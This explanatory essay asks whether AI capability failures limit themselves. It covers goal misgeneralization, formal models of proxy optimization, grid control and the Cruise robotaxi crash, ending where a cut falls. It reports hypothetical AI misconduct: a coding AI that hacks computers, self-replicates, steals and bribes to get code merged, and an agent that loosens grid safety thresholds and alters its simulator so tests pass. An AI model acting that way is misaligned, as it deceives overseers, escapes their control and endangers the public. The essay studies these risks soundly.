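# Can incompetent AI be catastrophic? High-stakes accidents and the claim that capability failures limit themselves

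## The claim that incompetence limits itself, and the objection from high-stakes systems

AI alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals that their designers or users intend. Researchers in the field distinguish two kinds of failure. A system may be unable to do its task in a particular situation, as when a driving system does not recognise an object on the road, or it may skilfully pursue a goal that nobody intended. Many alignment researchers consider the second kind more dangerous, partly because they accept the self-limiting claim, which holds that a system that cannot act effectively cannot do much damage.

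Critics answer that much software does harm because it does its job badly. Computers steer cars and aircraft, trade shares, guide medical treatment and fire missiles, and an error in any of these uses can kill people or ruin a company without any goal behind it. Accidents in these fields can test the claim, but whether they refute it depends on the version being tested, because its proponents have not all worded it the same way.

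### One agent, two failures

An experiment at the AI laboratory DeepMind shows both kinds of failure in the same program. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested an agent (a program that observes an environment and acts in it) from earlier work on how agents learn by watching others. The agent moves through a simulated space with obstacles and five coloured spheres. The order for visiting the spheres is random in each episode, and the agent does not know it at the start. It gains reward for reaching the correct next sphere and loses reward for reaching a wrong one. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program's behaviour towards whatever earns reward, alongside an expert bot that often visited the spheres in the right order and sometimes dropped out partway. It learned to follow the expert and to keep to the same order after the expert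 had gone.

Shah and colleagues then tested the agent under changed conditions. When they flipped its view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. In another test, they kept the normal view but replaced the expert with an "anti-expert", a bot that always heads for a wrong sphere. The agent followed it, navigating the obstacles as well as before, and collected repeated penalties. The agent could observe its past rewards, so it had the information it needed to leave the partner and explore. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a reward of 0 or 1. Over 100 random seeds, the agent paired with the anti-expert did far worse on average than an agent acting at random.

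The flipped view produced a *capability failure*, in which a system fails because it cannot do the task in its situation. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) defines capability misgeneralization, the form this failure takes when a learned system meets unfamiliar conditions, as acting incompetently outside the range of situations that training covered. The anti-expert produced *goal misgeneralization*, in which a learned system keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them for a goal other than the intended one. The designers had specified the reward correctly, and the agent was never rewarded for following anybody. But as long as the partner was an expert, following it meant visiting the spheres in the right order, so an agent with either goal could perform well in training. Goal misgeneralization is one source of a wider problem, *wrong-goal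 pursuit*, which also covers systems that competently pursue a badly chosen objective.

Shah and colleagues define a system's "goal" by its behaviour, without requiring it to represent the goal internally or desire anything. They count a system as capable of a task if a little tuning, such as a better prompt or brief retraining, would get it to do the task well. Its behaviour is consistent with a goal if an observer can view that behaviour as doing some task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system in a new setting is capable of the intended goal, but its behaviour is consistent with a different goal and not with the intended one.

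Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give a more mathematical test. They compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the record of what the program did. One treats the program as an agent optimizing some reward function, averaged over many possible reward functions. The other treats it as a "device", a fixed rule with no aim, averaged over many such rules. Goal misgeneralization occurs when reward in the new environment is low and, on average, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. In a small grid maze, the calculation gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy walking to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and about 0.07 for a policy that got stuck once its starting point had moved. Langosco and colleagues warn that the computation soon becomes intractable in large environments, so nobody can classify a real accident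 this way.

Outside such small worlds, the boundary between incompetence and misgeneralized goals blurs. Shah and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that was more likely to label an image malignant if it contained a ruler, and they suggest reading this as a misgeneralized goal of detecting rulers. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, discuss predictive-policing models that learn shallow or biased associations from their training data, and they classify the resulting damage as "Harms from Incompetence". The underlying fault is much the same in both cases. An advocate of the self-limiting claim could therefore defend it by reclassifying an awkward accident as a misgeneralized goal after the fact.

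### How its proponents word the claim

Near the start of their paper, Langosco and colleagues write that goal misgeneralization "might be more dangerous" than capability generalization failure, because an agent that capably pursues an incorrect goal can use its capabilities to reach "arbitrarily bad states". This means there is no limit to how bad the outcome can get, a claim based on a proof by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. By contrast, they write, "the only risks from capability generalization failures are those of accidents due to incompetence." The first claim is tentative, and the second concedes that incompetence can cause accidents, but the passage doesn't estimate how large those accidents could be. In the slides for their conference talk, they describe the threat from goal misgeneralization as non-random failure directed at achieving a goal.

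Shah and colleagues also limit their claim to potential harm. They note that robustness problems include every case of poor behaviour in new conditions, even random behaviour. In goal misgeneralization, they say, the system keeps some competence and behaves coherently, so it can have a higher impact and be significantly more harmful. They add that they built many of their examples to display the phenomenon, so these are little evidence of how often it occurs. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific review of general-purpose AI, found little evidence at the time that goal misgeneralization was a major cause of misalignment in such systems. One can therefore defend the claim without holding that wrong goals have so far done more damage than incompetence.

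*What is goal misgeneralization?*, an online explainer for general readers, states the claim without the hedges. It sets out the combinations in which capabilities and goals may or may not carry over from training to deployment. Where capabilities fail to carry over, it concludes that "we don't care, because it's incompetent and not capable of anything", whether the system is "trying" to do the right thing or the wrong one. A few paragraphs later, the page repeats the milder sentences of Langosco and colleagues, including their mention of accidents. The page does not appear to acknowledge that this conflicts with its earlier conclusion, since an accident is something one may well care about.

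A third version of the claim rests on engineering experience. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) is Google DeepMind's account of how it plans to prevent very large harms from advanced AI. It distinguishes "misalignment", where a system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, from "mistakes", where a system causes harm without knowing that it will. In its example of a mistake, an AI agent running a power grid does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and burns it out, and people lose power. Shah and colleagues argue that because mistakes involve no adversary, ordinary safety engineering such as testing should work about as well against them as it does against human error. Since safety engineering has already made severe harm from human error extremely unlikely, they expect severe harm from AI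 mistakes to be much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. They therefore set mistakes aside.

"Severe harm" in this argument means harm on a scale that significantly damages humanity, and the authors say that the good record on human error partly reflects how high that bar is. A blackout that kills hundreds of people would fall far short of it. The comparison with human error also assumes that AI errors, like human errors, are spread out. Two operators in different control rooms seldom make the same slip in the same minute, but a thousand copies of one program may do so if they meet the same condition. Such a *correlated failure*, in which many copies of a system fail at once from the same cause, has no close human counterpart.

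### Three things the claim could mean

"Incompetence limits itself" has at least three readings, and an accident that refutes one of them can leave another untouched.

On the *small-harm* reading, capability failures do little damage. The explainer's "we don't care" is justified only if something like this is true. One large accident caused by incompetence is enough to refute this reading as a general rule, though a defender could still claim that capability failures do little damage on average.

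The *self-stopping* reading concerns duration. It holds that a system that can no longer do its task properly soon runs out of effective things to do, so the failure ends without anyone stepping in. The agent with the flipped view, for example, came to rest near the edge of the map. The relevant evidence from an accident is what ended it. A fault that repeats until a person cuts the power, or until nothing is left to damage, counts against this reading, however small the losses were.

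The *ceiling* reading holds that the system's surroundings set a maximum on the harm, though that maximum may be high and the harm may go on for some time. This reading best fits the wording of Langosco and colleagues, who contrast accidents with outcomes that have no limit on how bad they can be. It is also the hardest reading to refute, which is both a strength and a weakness, because after any accident somebody can say that the surroundings allowed exactly that much harm. The reading is informative only if someone could have worked out the ceiling beforehand, from a description of what the system was connected to and what could stop it, and if the accident then stayed below it.

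The sphere experiment by Shah and colleagues supports the small-harm reading less than it first appears to. In their game, nothing gets worse while the agent stands still, so the harmless baseline of 0 or 1 is a result of the game's rules. Many real tasks have no such baseline. An aircraft in flight can crash if its controller does nothing, and a hospital patient can deteriorate while the alarm stays silent.

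### The objection: machines that are too stupid

In *Smart Machines are Not a Threat to Humanity* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2017), the computer scientist Alan Bundy made the best-known case for worrying about incompetence. He argues that any threat from AI comes from machines that are too dumb. The successful systems of the time were narrow. Deep Blue, for instance, could beat the world chess champion but could not move a piece on a physical board. Bundy argues that people who see such a performance assume general intelligence behind it, as they would with a human champion, and then trust the system where it has no competence. For example, a medical program might recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range, or a self-driving car might crash in a situation that nobody anticipated. On Bundy's account, the danger comes from the mismatch between what a system can do and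 what people let it do, so he proposes that systems carry a model of their own limits and warn users when a task falls outside them.

Bundy's forecast that AI would stay narrow looks wrong now that one language model can write programs, answer medical questions and operate a computer. The argument about accidents does not depend on that forecast, because a system with broad abilities can still face a situation it cannot handle, and people may be quicker to give it authority because its abilities are broad.

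Bundy limits his own objection. Dumb machines, he writes, are a threat "to individual humans, but not to humanity". In a letter to the magazine, Myriam Abramson protested that the narrowness of a few famous programs does not show that smart machines are harmless. Bundy replied that she had missed his point and repeated the distinction. His article allows one exception, a dumb machine with the autonomy to release weapons of mass destruction. In his view, the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan of 1983, came close to this. Satellites were to detect a Soviet missile launch, and x-ray lasers were to destroy the missiles within seconds, too fast for any human to approve the decision. Bundy was among the computer scientists who argued that the most likely result was a false alarm that would start the nuclear war the system was meant to prevent. Earlier warning systems had reacted to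 a moonrise and to a flock of geese. He also cites the 2010 flash crash in the American stock market as a sign of how vulnerable a society can be to fast automated systems.

Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Washington, has put the objection more bluntly, saying that the problem with machines is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world" (UW CSE, *Pedro Domingos and Dan Weld on the future of Artificial Intelligence*, 2015). In the Portuguese newspaper *Expresso* in 2023, he said he knew of no case in which AI had caused damage by being too intelligent, while the damage from AI that was not intelligent enough was "immeasurable" (quoted in English in the blog post *Professor at the UWashington says that the biggest risk of artificial intelligence*).

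This is persuasive as a description of the record up to 2023, but it does not establish which failure is worse. No system in that period was capable enough to do great harm in pursuit of a wrong goal, so the record cannot show what such a system would do. The second half of Domingos's 2015 remark is more useful. Machines have "taken over" in the sense that people have already connected them to a great deal, and the quality of the machines' judgement did not determine how much.

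The disagreement has practical consequences because the two camps want different remedies. If incompetence is the danger, more capable systems are safer, and Shah and colleagues' 2025 paper lists improving capabilities as the first remedy for mistakes. But that remedy can backfire if the system has a wrong goal. Ngo and colleagues describe a program that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action will lead to and one that scores the results. Better predictions reduce capability misgeneralization, but if the scoring part is systematically biased, they also make the program more effective at reaching outcomes that it wrongly scores as good. Jha and colleagues find the same tension in work on language models. Researchers who worry about incompetence want models to make fewer false statements, while those who worry about AI systems escaping human control may object that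 a more accurate model, without specific countermeasures, is a more capable adversary.

### The reply from deployment context

Defenders of the self-limiting claim answer Bundy and Domingos by pointing to the *deployment context*: what a system is connected to, what it may do without human consent, how many copies run, and what can stop it. The most important part is the system's *authority*, the actions it can carry out without a human approving each one. The *ceiling* is the most harm a failure could do in a given deployment context. Defenders argue that the deployment context caps the harm of incompetence, because a system that is failing for lack of ability cannot enlarge its own authority or outmanoeuvre the people who would switch it off. They accept that the harm of wrong-goal pursuit is not capped in this way, because a competent system may find that getting round those limits serves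 its goal.

A hypothetical story in Shah and colleagues' 2022 paper shows the mechanism. A company trains an AI system to write changes to software, and human programmers approve each change by clicking "merge". The system ends up with the goal of getting people to click the button, which in training was indistinguishable from the goal of writing useful code. Once it is capable enough, it breaks into other computers, runs illicit copies of itself there, steals money and bribes people to click. It started with only internet access and permission to propose code, and acquired everything else through skill. Shah and colleagues call the story speculative and quite implausible as written, but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

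Making this reply means giving up the claim that incompetent AI can do only small harm, and the reply doesn't rely on the claim that such failures stop themselves. It is also close to what Bundy already believed. In his exception for weapons of mass destruction, the machine's authority changes but its intelligence doesn't. Shah and colleagues (2025) advise developers to avoid deploying AI where the stakes are extreme, which would limit how much harm a failure could cause.

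The reply overstates the contrast for weak systems. The agent that followed the anti-expert skillfully pursued a wrong goal, but its losses still ended with the episode because nothing it did could affect anything outside the simulation. A system pursuing a wrong goal can cause harm beyond its deployment context only above some level of ability, and that level has to be found empirically. The reply could also fail if there is a *cascade*, a failure that spreads because other systems react to it. The 2022 paper describes how this could happen in a world with many powerful AI systems. A change in some condition that had always held during training might make a few systems fail, which would push the world further from anything the others had encountered and cause more failures. The most damage one system could do alone would then be a poor guide to the total damage.

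The reply also treats incompetence as all-or-nothing. In the flipped-view test, the agent lost all its skills at once and could do nothing coherent, but machines in use often fail only partially. A car may misread what is in front of it and still steer and accelerate well, and it can then cause harm through the skills that still work. Such a car is not seeking more authority, so the example can be consistent with the ceiling reading, but the car is not a helpless machine that can hardly do damage.

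### Why software that learns nothing counts as evidence

Several of the best-documented accidents involve conventional programs, in which engineers wrote every rule and no training took place. These accidents are relevant to AI because the objection concerns authority, and a program can hold authority without learning. Bundy writes that any computer system in a safety-critical or security-critical role is a potential threat, and that AI differs chiefly in the unrealistic expectations people have of it. The reasoning behind the self-limiting claim, that a system that cannot act effectively cannot do much damage, should also apply to a flight-control program with a faulty sensor as much as to a neural network in unfamiliar surroundings.

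However, such programs can show how much harm incompetence does under a given level of authority, how long the harm lasts and what ends it, but they provide very little evidence about systems that could look for ways around the people trying to stop them. A fixed rule that repeats an error does not do this. Engineers can also usually reconstruct ordinary software failures line by line, which makes these accidents easier to classify than those of learned systems and may make them look more preventable than future accidents will be.

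## Two mathematical models of why competence is the danger

Langosco and colleagues cite a theorem for their claim that an agent with a wrong goal can reach arbitrarily bad states. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved it for an agent whose goal leaves out something that people value. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) also compared skilled pursuit of a wrong goal with ignorance, and concluded that under its conditions catastrophe comes from competence, while random behaviour is safe. This is the most exact statement of the self-limiting claim, and its assumptions are easier to check than those of the verbal versions.

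### A goal that leaves something out

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state of the world is a list of attribute levels, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. A person's utility $U(s)$ rises with every attribute, but the attributes compete for a limited resource. A cost function $C(s)$ also rises with every attribute, and only states with $C(s) \le 0$ are possible. Each attribute $i$ has a lowest possible level $b_i$. The person can change the world only through a robot, and gives it a *proxy*, a stand-in goal that depends on fewer than $L$ of the attributes. The robot raises the proxy step by step, and in the long run gets as close as it can to the highest value the resource limit allows.

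The paper's example is a system that ranks content for users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. As the system optimizes, total utility rises for a while, levels off and then drops quickly. Choosing any other two attributes also ends in a loss.

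To see why, suppose the robot has settled in a state where an omitted attribute is still above its lowest level. The robot could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resource for something the proxy counts. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have settled there. Therefore, if the robot settles anywhere, every omitted attribute must be at its lowest level.

That need not be a disaster. For utility to become arbitrarily low, two conditions have to hold:

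- For every utility level $u$, the set of possible states with utility of at least $u$ is compact, meaning closed and bounded. Loosely, a big enough push in any direction makes the world either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns are the typical reason: the more of an attribute people already have, the less utility another unit of resource adds.
- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. For every $u$ there is a level $B$ such that, if the attribute's floor lies below $B$, optimization drives utility down to $u$ or lower.

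Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that compactness is necessary. Without it, they can construct a proxy that the robot can maximize while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. The condition about floors matters more for the self-limiting claim, because it means harm is unlimited only if nothing stops the omitted attribute from falling.

### An example with three attributes

A small example, which is not in their paper, shows how much utility can be lost. Let utility be $\ln a + \ln b + \ln c$, let the resource limit be $a + b + c = 3$, and let the proxy be $\ln a + \ln b$, which omits $c$. An equal split gives the highest possible utility, 0. The table shows what happens as an agent moves the resource from $c$ equally into $a$ and $b$.

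| $c$ | $a$ and $b$, each | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.45 | −0.25 |
| 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.67 | −0.94 |
| 0.1 | 1.45 | 0.74 | −1.56 |
| 0.01 | 1.495 | 0.80 | −3.80 |
| 0.001 | 1.4995 | 0.81 | −6.10 |

The proxy can never exceed about 0.81, so the agent has little left to gain once $c$ is down to 0.1. But each further tenfold cut in $c$ still raises the proxy slightly, and it lowers the person's utility by more than 2 units. The total loss is unbounded, because $\ln c$ falls without limit as $c$ approaches zero.

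An ignorant agent might instead pick a split at random, with every split equally likely. The average of $\ln a$ is then $\ln 3 - 3/2$, and likewise for $b$ and $c$, so average utility is $3(\ln 3 - 3/2)$, or about −1.2. This is bad, but much less bad than the −3.8 that results from pursuing the proxy down to $c = 0.01$. However, about 4% of random splits are at least as bad as −3.8, because chance sometimes leaves one attribute with next to nothing. An agent that drew a new split every day would probably draw one of these within a month, and if the damage were irreversible, better splits on other days would not make up for it.

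Now suppose that something outside the agent's control, such as a physical barrier or a separate supply, keeps $c$ at 0.2 or more. The agent maximizes its proxy at $a = b = 1.4$ and $c = 0.2$, which gives a utility of about −0.9. A random split with the same minimum for $c$ averages about −1.0. Skilled pursuit of the wrong goal is then no worse than splitting at random, and the deployment context limits the harm it can do.

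The floors $b_i$ are fixed in this model, and no action can change them. A defender of the self-limiting claim will object that a competent agent might remove the barrier. That may be true, but it is not part of the model, so the argument that a skilled system can escape its deployment context needs separate support.

### When waste is worse than skill

Every agent in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model raises its proxy, so their main theorem does not compare competence with incompetence. Their discussion of remedies comes closer. In one remedy, the person checks the world at regular intervals and either revises the proxy or switches the robot off. In the worst case, the robot destroys a huge amount of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, so the person's only safe choice is to switch it off at once, which yields no benefit.

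To get a better result, they assume that the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it sacrifices attributes left out of the proxy only as much as improving the proxy requires. The person must also include the attributes that currently matter most in the proxy. Small steps then reliably help, as long as the robot does not change the world too fast for the person to react or interfere with the person's ability to adjust the proxy. But efficiency is a kind of competence, so in this part of the model a clumsy robot with an incomplete goal is more dangerous than a skilled one. The limit on the robot's speed and the ability to switch it off protect the person.

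### Catastrophe as performance between two kinds of ignorance

Marklund and colleagues include the comparison with incompetence in their definitions. In their model, an agent chooses a policy $\pi$, a complete way of acting, and the environment $\rho^*$ produces an outcome $o$ with probability $\rho^*(o \mid \pi)$. The designer's true reward $r^*(o)$ lies between −1 and 1. Because nobody can write down $r^*$ in full, the agent maximizes a proxy reward $\hat r$ instead. Marklund and colleagues call such objectives "consequentialist" because the reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reached it. They assume that the agent knows the environment and finds the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

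An *uninformed policy* is a way of acting that carries no information about the environment or about what people want. The standard example is an untrained neural network with random settings. Formally, the mutual information $\mathbb{I}(\tilde\pi; \rho^*, r^*)$, which measures how many bits you learn about one thing from knowing another, is zero. $V_0$ is the expected true reward of the *best* uninformed policy.

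An *uninformed reward function* also contains no information about the environment or the true reward, but the agent maximizing it knows the environment and is very good at getting what the function rewards. $\bar V$ is the expected true reward under the best such function, and $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of that reward.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the difference with a humanoid robot. If it acts on random settings, it will fall over and stay down, much as the sphere-visiting agent with the flipped view got stuck. If a superintelligent robot maximizes a random reward function, it may rearrange the world into something unrelated to what anybody wants. They therefore expect $\bar V$ to be close to zero and $V_0$ to be far above it. They set a safety threshold $V^\dagger$ between $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ and $V_0$, and call performance below it catastrophic.

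This definition settles part of the question in advance. Because the threshold is never above $V_0$, the best uninformed policy can never count as catastrophic. The threshold also depends on the job. If even the best uninformed policy for some job killed people, $V_0$ would be low and the threshold would be at least as low.

### How much information a safe goal needs

Their main theorem concerns an agent that fully optimizes its proxy. If its expected true reward is at least $V^\dagger$, then

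$$\mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat r) \ \ge\ \frac{1}{\sup_{o} p_{\text{att}}(o)}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right).$$

The left side is the number of bits that the proxy carries about the true reward. On the right, $p_{\text{att}}(o)$ is the chance that a capable agent aiming for outcome $o$ could bring it about, averaged over the environments it might face. The other factor, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are, in this case those of two biased coins that land heads with probabilities $V^\dagger$ and $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$. The designer needs a lot of information if even the easiest outcome is hard to attain, or if a world optimized towards an arbitrary goal would be nearly worthless.

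Marklund and colleagues explain the result with a simple case, illustrated here with added numbers. Every outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0), and 1% of outcomes are safe. The outcomes fall into a million groups. The agent will be able to reach only one group, and the designer doesn't know which. The agent will take the outcome that the proxy ranks highest in that group. For an even chance of safety, the proxy must rank a safe outcome first in about half the groups. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes about 2.3 bits of information per group, or 2.3 million bits in total.

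That is less than 300 kilobytes, roughly the text of a short novel. The theorem makes a safe goal impractical only if the inputs are far more extreme, and Marklund and colleagues argue that they are. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a designer would need millions or billions of safe outcomes as a contingency plan. For the divergence factor alone to reach a terabyte with a threshold of 0.5, however, $\bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ would have to be about $2^{-16{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$. They argue informally for quantities on this scale but do not measure them.

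The theorem also has conditions that real systems are unlikely to meet. The rewards of different outcomes must be independent and identically distributed, so knowing that one blackout is bad tells the agent nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this by sorting outcomes into clusters, with perfect generalization within each cluster and none between them. Marklund and colleagues argue that the bound may stay just as large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalization to future work. The set of results the agent can achieve must also carry no information about what the designer values. Finally, the designer sets the proxy once, before the agent learns about its environment, so the theorem does not cover a designer who keeps correcting the proxy.

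None of this proves that ignorance is harmless, because in the simple case Marklund and colleagues assume that a random policy is more likely to be safe than a random outcome. The theorem then shows how hard it is for a skilled optimizer to stay above the threshold.

### The right amount of capability

If full optimization is dangerous and ignorance is useless, something in between may be better than either. Marklund and colleagues prove a version of this and call it "Goldilocks' Law". The agent starts from $P_0$, an even mixture of the best uninformed policies, and chooses a new mixture $P$ that maximizes

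$$\lambda \cdot (\text{expected proxy reward}) - d_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, P_0).$$

The number $\lambda$ is the optimization pressure. A small $\lambda$ keeps the agent close to its starting behaviour, and a large one gives the proxy more weight. However small the limit on the number of bits, some proxy within it and some positive $\lambda$ make expected true reward exceed $V_0$. This requires that the best uninformed policies can differ in how well they turn out.

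Marklund and colleagues compare this restriction to common practices such as keeping a language model close to its original version during reinforcement learning or stopping training early. But the theorem shows only that a suitable proxy and $\lambda$ exist. It gives no method for finding them, and the gain over $V_0$ may be tiny.

"Limited capability" here means staying near a default policy that is already as good as an uninformed policy can be. This poorly describes most capability failures, since a driving system that misreads the road is not staying near a safe default. The result also depends on there being several defaults. If doing nothing is the only best uninformed policy, $P_0$ contains only that policy, the condition fails, and the formula keeps the agent idle at any $\lambda$.

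### A coding agent for a power grid

Marklund and colleagues apply their definitions to a coding agent that develops and maintains the software a utility company uses to manage an energy grid. If the agent does nothing, humans continue to run the grid as they do now. If the agent acts at random, Marklund and colleagues expect only small disruptions, because it would need significant competence even to produce a code change that the company accepts.

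The danger in the example comes from a skilled agent with a poor proxy, which rewards few outages and good results in periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which occur when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to reduce outages, then modifies the simulator so the code still passes. The agent scores well while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows.

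The random agent is harmless in this story because people must approve its changes before they reach the grid, and they reject random text. The company could remove this step without altering the agent, so the agent is harmless only because its authority is limited. Some companies did give coding agents direct access to live systems, and accidents followed in 2025 and 2026. The high-stakes objection is to the assumption that an uninformed policy starts with little authority.

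Research on automated grid control shows what happens in the example when there is no reviewer. According to *Design and implementation of an environment for Learning to Run a Power Network* (Lerousseau, 2021), grid operators can disconnect lines, change the output of power stations and rewire the connections inside a substation. A line that carries too much current can melt, and replacing it takes several weeks and can cost millions of euros. RTE, the French transmission operator, offers a simulator called Grid2Op in which a program uses these controls directly. In one tutorial scenario, a line has failed and the grid collapses after 9 time steps if the program does nothing. The right rewiring keeps it running for at least 51 more steps. According to the tutorial, a "random" action at one substation can have dramatic effects all over the grid, but it demonstrates this with a single hand-picked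 action, so it does not show how often random actions do such damage.

Still, idleness and random action clearly differ on a grid. RTE notes in the simulator's documentation that doing nothing is often the best solution. In the scoring system that *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* (2025) describes, an idle program scores 0, and a program that does worse can score as low as −100. This is awkward for Marklund and colleagues, who acknowledge that uninformed policies can differ in quality but expect them to be about equally good in the settings they have in mind, so that $V_0$ describes any of them. Where a program has direct control, $V_0$ may describe only the idle policy. Random switching could fall well below it, and possibly below the threshold for catastrophe, in which case incompetence could be catastrophic by their own definition.

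Engineers do not trust untrained programs with such authority. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Electricity Network Operation* (2020), trial-and-error training on a physical power network is not possible, so researchers needed a simulator. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) warns that a learning method that often picks random actions could constantly crash a helicopter. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) shares the worry about helicopters and industrial control systems, but adds that a coherently chosen bad policy could do even more harm than random actions. If that is right, competently pursuing a bad plan can be more dangerous than acting at random, even where random actions are unsafe.

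A real grid also has some protection against single errors. Lerousseau notes that overloaded lines disconnect automatically, and that operators try to keep the grid able to survive the loss of any one element. One random command might therefore do little damage, but a long series of them could use up this protection.

### Systems that know most of what they need

Systems that fail in practice are seldom random. People give them authority because they usually work, and a system that usually works carries a lot of information about its environment. In the grid example, a coding agent might write clean, plausible code that passes review and still have no information about how the grid behaves in a rare condition. Winning approval takes some competence, but it may take much less than safety requires.

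The North American blackout of 14 August 2003 began with a fault in software that FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, had already accepted. An alarm in its control room stopped working, so the operators did not know that three high-voltage lines had failed after touching trees. They took no action that might have contained the outage, and 50 million people lost power (*Los Angeles Times*, *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*). The Register (2004) attributed the alarm failure to a race condition, an error in which two processes can change the same data at the same time. The error could occur only within a window of milliseconds. Engineers found it about eight weeks after the blackout and had to slow the software down to reproduce the crash.

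The alarm was only one of several causes, and the investigators also blamed the regional grid operator. But the case undermines the assumption that an idle system leaves things as they were, because operators who rely on an alarm are misled when it fails to sound.

Neither model includes a system with the right goal but false beliefs about the world, though the three-attribute example can be extended to cover one. Suppose an agent maximizes the true utility, $\ln a + \ln b + \ln c$, but its gauge for $c$ reads 1.485 too high. It trusts the gauge, so it sets $a$ and $b$ to 1.495 and leaves $c$ at 0.01, which the gauge also shows as 1.495. The resulting utility is −3.8, the same as for the agent that ignored $c$. A floor of 0.2 under $c$ would limit the harm from both agents in the same way.

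This agent has suffered a capability failure, but it does not behave like an uninformed policy, so the assumption that random behaviour is safe does not apply to it. The models do not describe how harm changes as a system goes from knowing nothing to knowing almost everything, or how much authority people give it along the way. The two agents in the example respond differently to better information. If someone repairs the gauge, the agent with the right goal returns to an equal split, provided the loss of $c$ is reversible, but the agent with the proxy keeps $c$ at 0.01 because nothing it could learn about $c$ affects its goal.

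## A robotaxi drags a pedestrian: San Francisco, 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors (GM) subsidiary that ran a paid ride service in the city. The taxi ran over her, stopped, and then drove about 20 feet with her underneath. Like the agent with the faulty gauge, the taxi's software misjudged its situation and chose an action that would have been reasonable if its judgment had been correct.

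Cruise (2024) released the findings of two firms it had hired to investigate. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the technical causes. Neither firm reviewed Cruise's general safety practices. Smith (2024), a legal scholar who studies automated driving, notes that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in autonomous vehicle safety, combined the two accounts into one timeline and judged the car's design more harshly than Exponent did.

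### The crash second by second

The robotaxi and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light. When it turned green, both drove towards a crosswalk on the far side of the junction. The woman had entered the crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane, then paused in front of the Nissan because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below come from Exponent's analysis and Koopman's merged timeline, and are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

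| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk. The robotaxi is moving at about 5.5 mph. |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane. It has accelerated to about 13.5 mph. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 21.5 feet ahead of it. |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software sends commands to brake and steer. |
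| 0 | The robotaxi hits her at 18.6 mph. The software registers a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The robotaxi comes to a stop. |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again, dragging her at up to 7.7 mph. |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between wheel speeds triggers a fault response, and the car begins to stop. |
| 8.8 | It comes to its final stop. |

Exponent and Koopman disagree about the first impact. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too, but it also calculated that the robotaxi could have avoided her entirely by requesting the brakes 0.78 seconds before impact, just as she landed. The command came half a second later. Koopman counts that delay as a failure, along with the earlier acceleration. The car more than doubled its speed while she was walking through its lane, because a learned model predicted that she would be gone before it arrived. The prediction was correct,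 but California law requires drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The software also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that showed a possible collision between them, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the robotaxi's own route.

There is no such dispute about the car's second movement. Exponent accepts that an attentive driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without looking.

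The software used tracking data from just before the impact to decide where an object had struck the car. The car's body hid most of the woman from its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. The lidar could detect only her raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was programmed to pull over in the outermost lane, away from traffic. Engineers call the stable stop at the end of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition", although Koopman points out that the name does not guarantee minimal risk. The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so the software rejected the spot and the car drove on.

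Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the accident. The parts worked as specified, but the design was inadequate for the situation.

### A false belief is not a wrong goal

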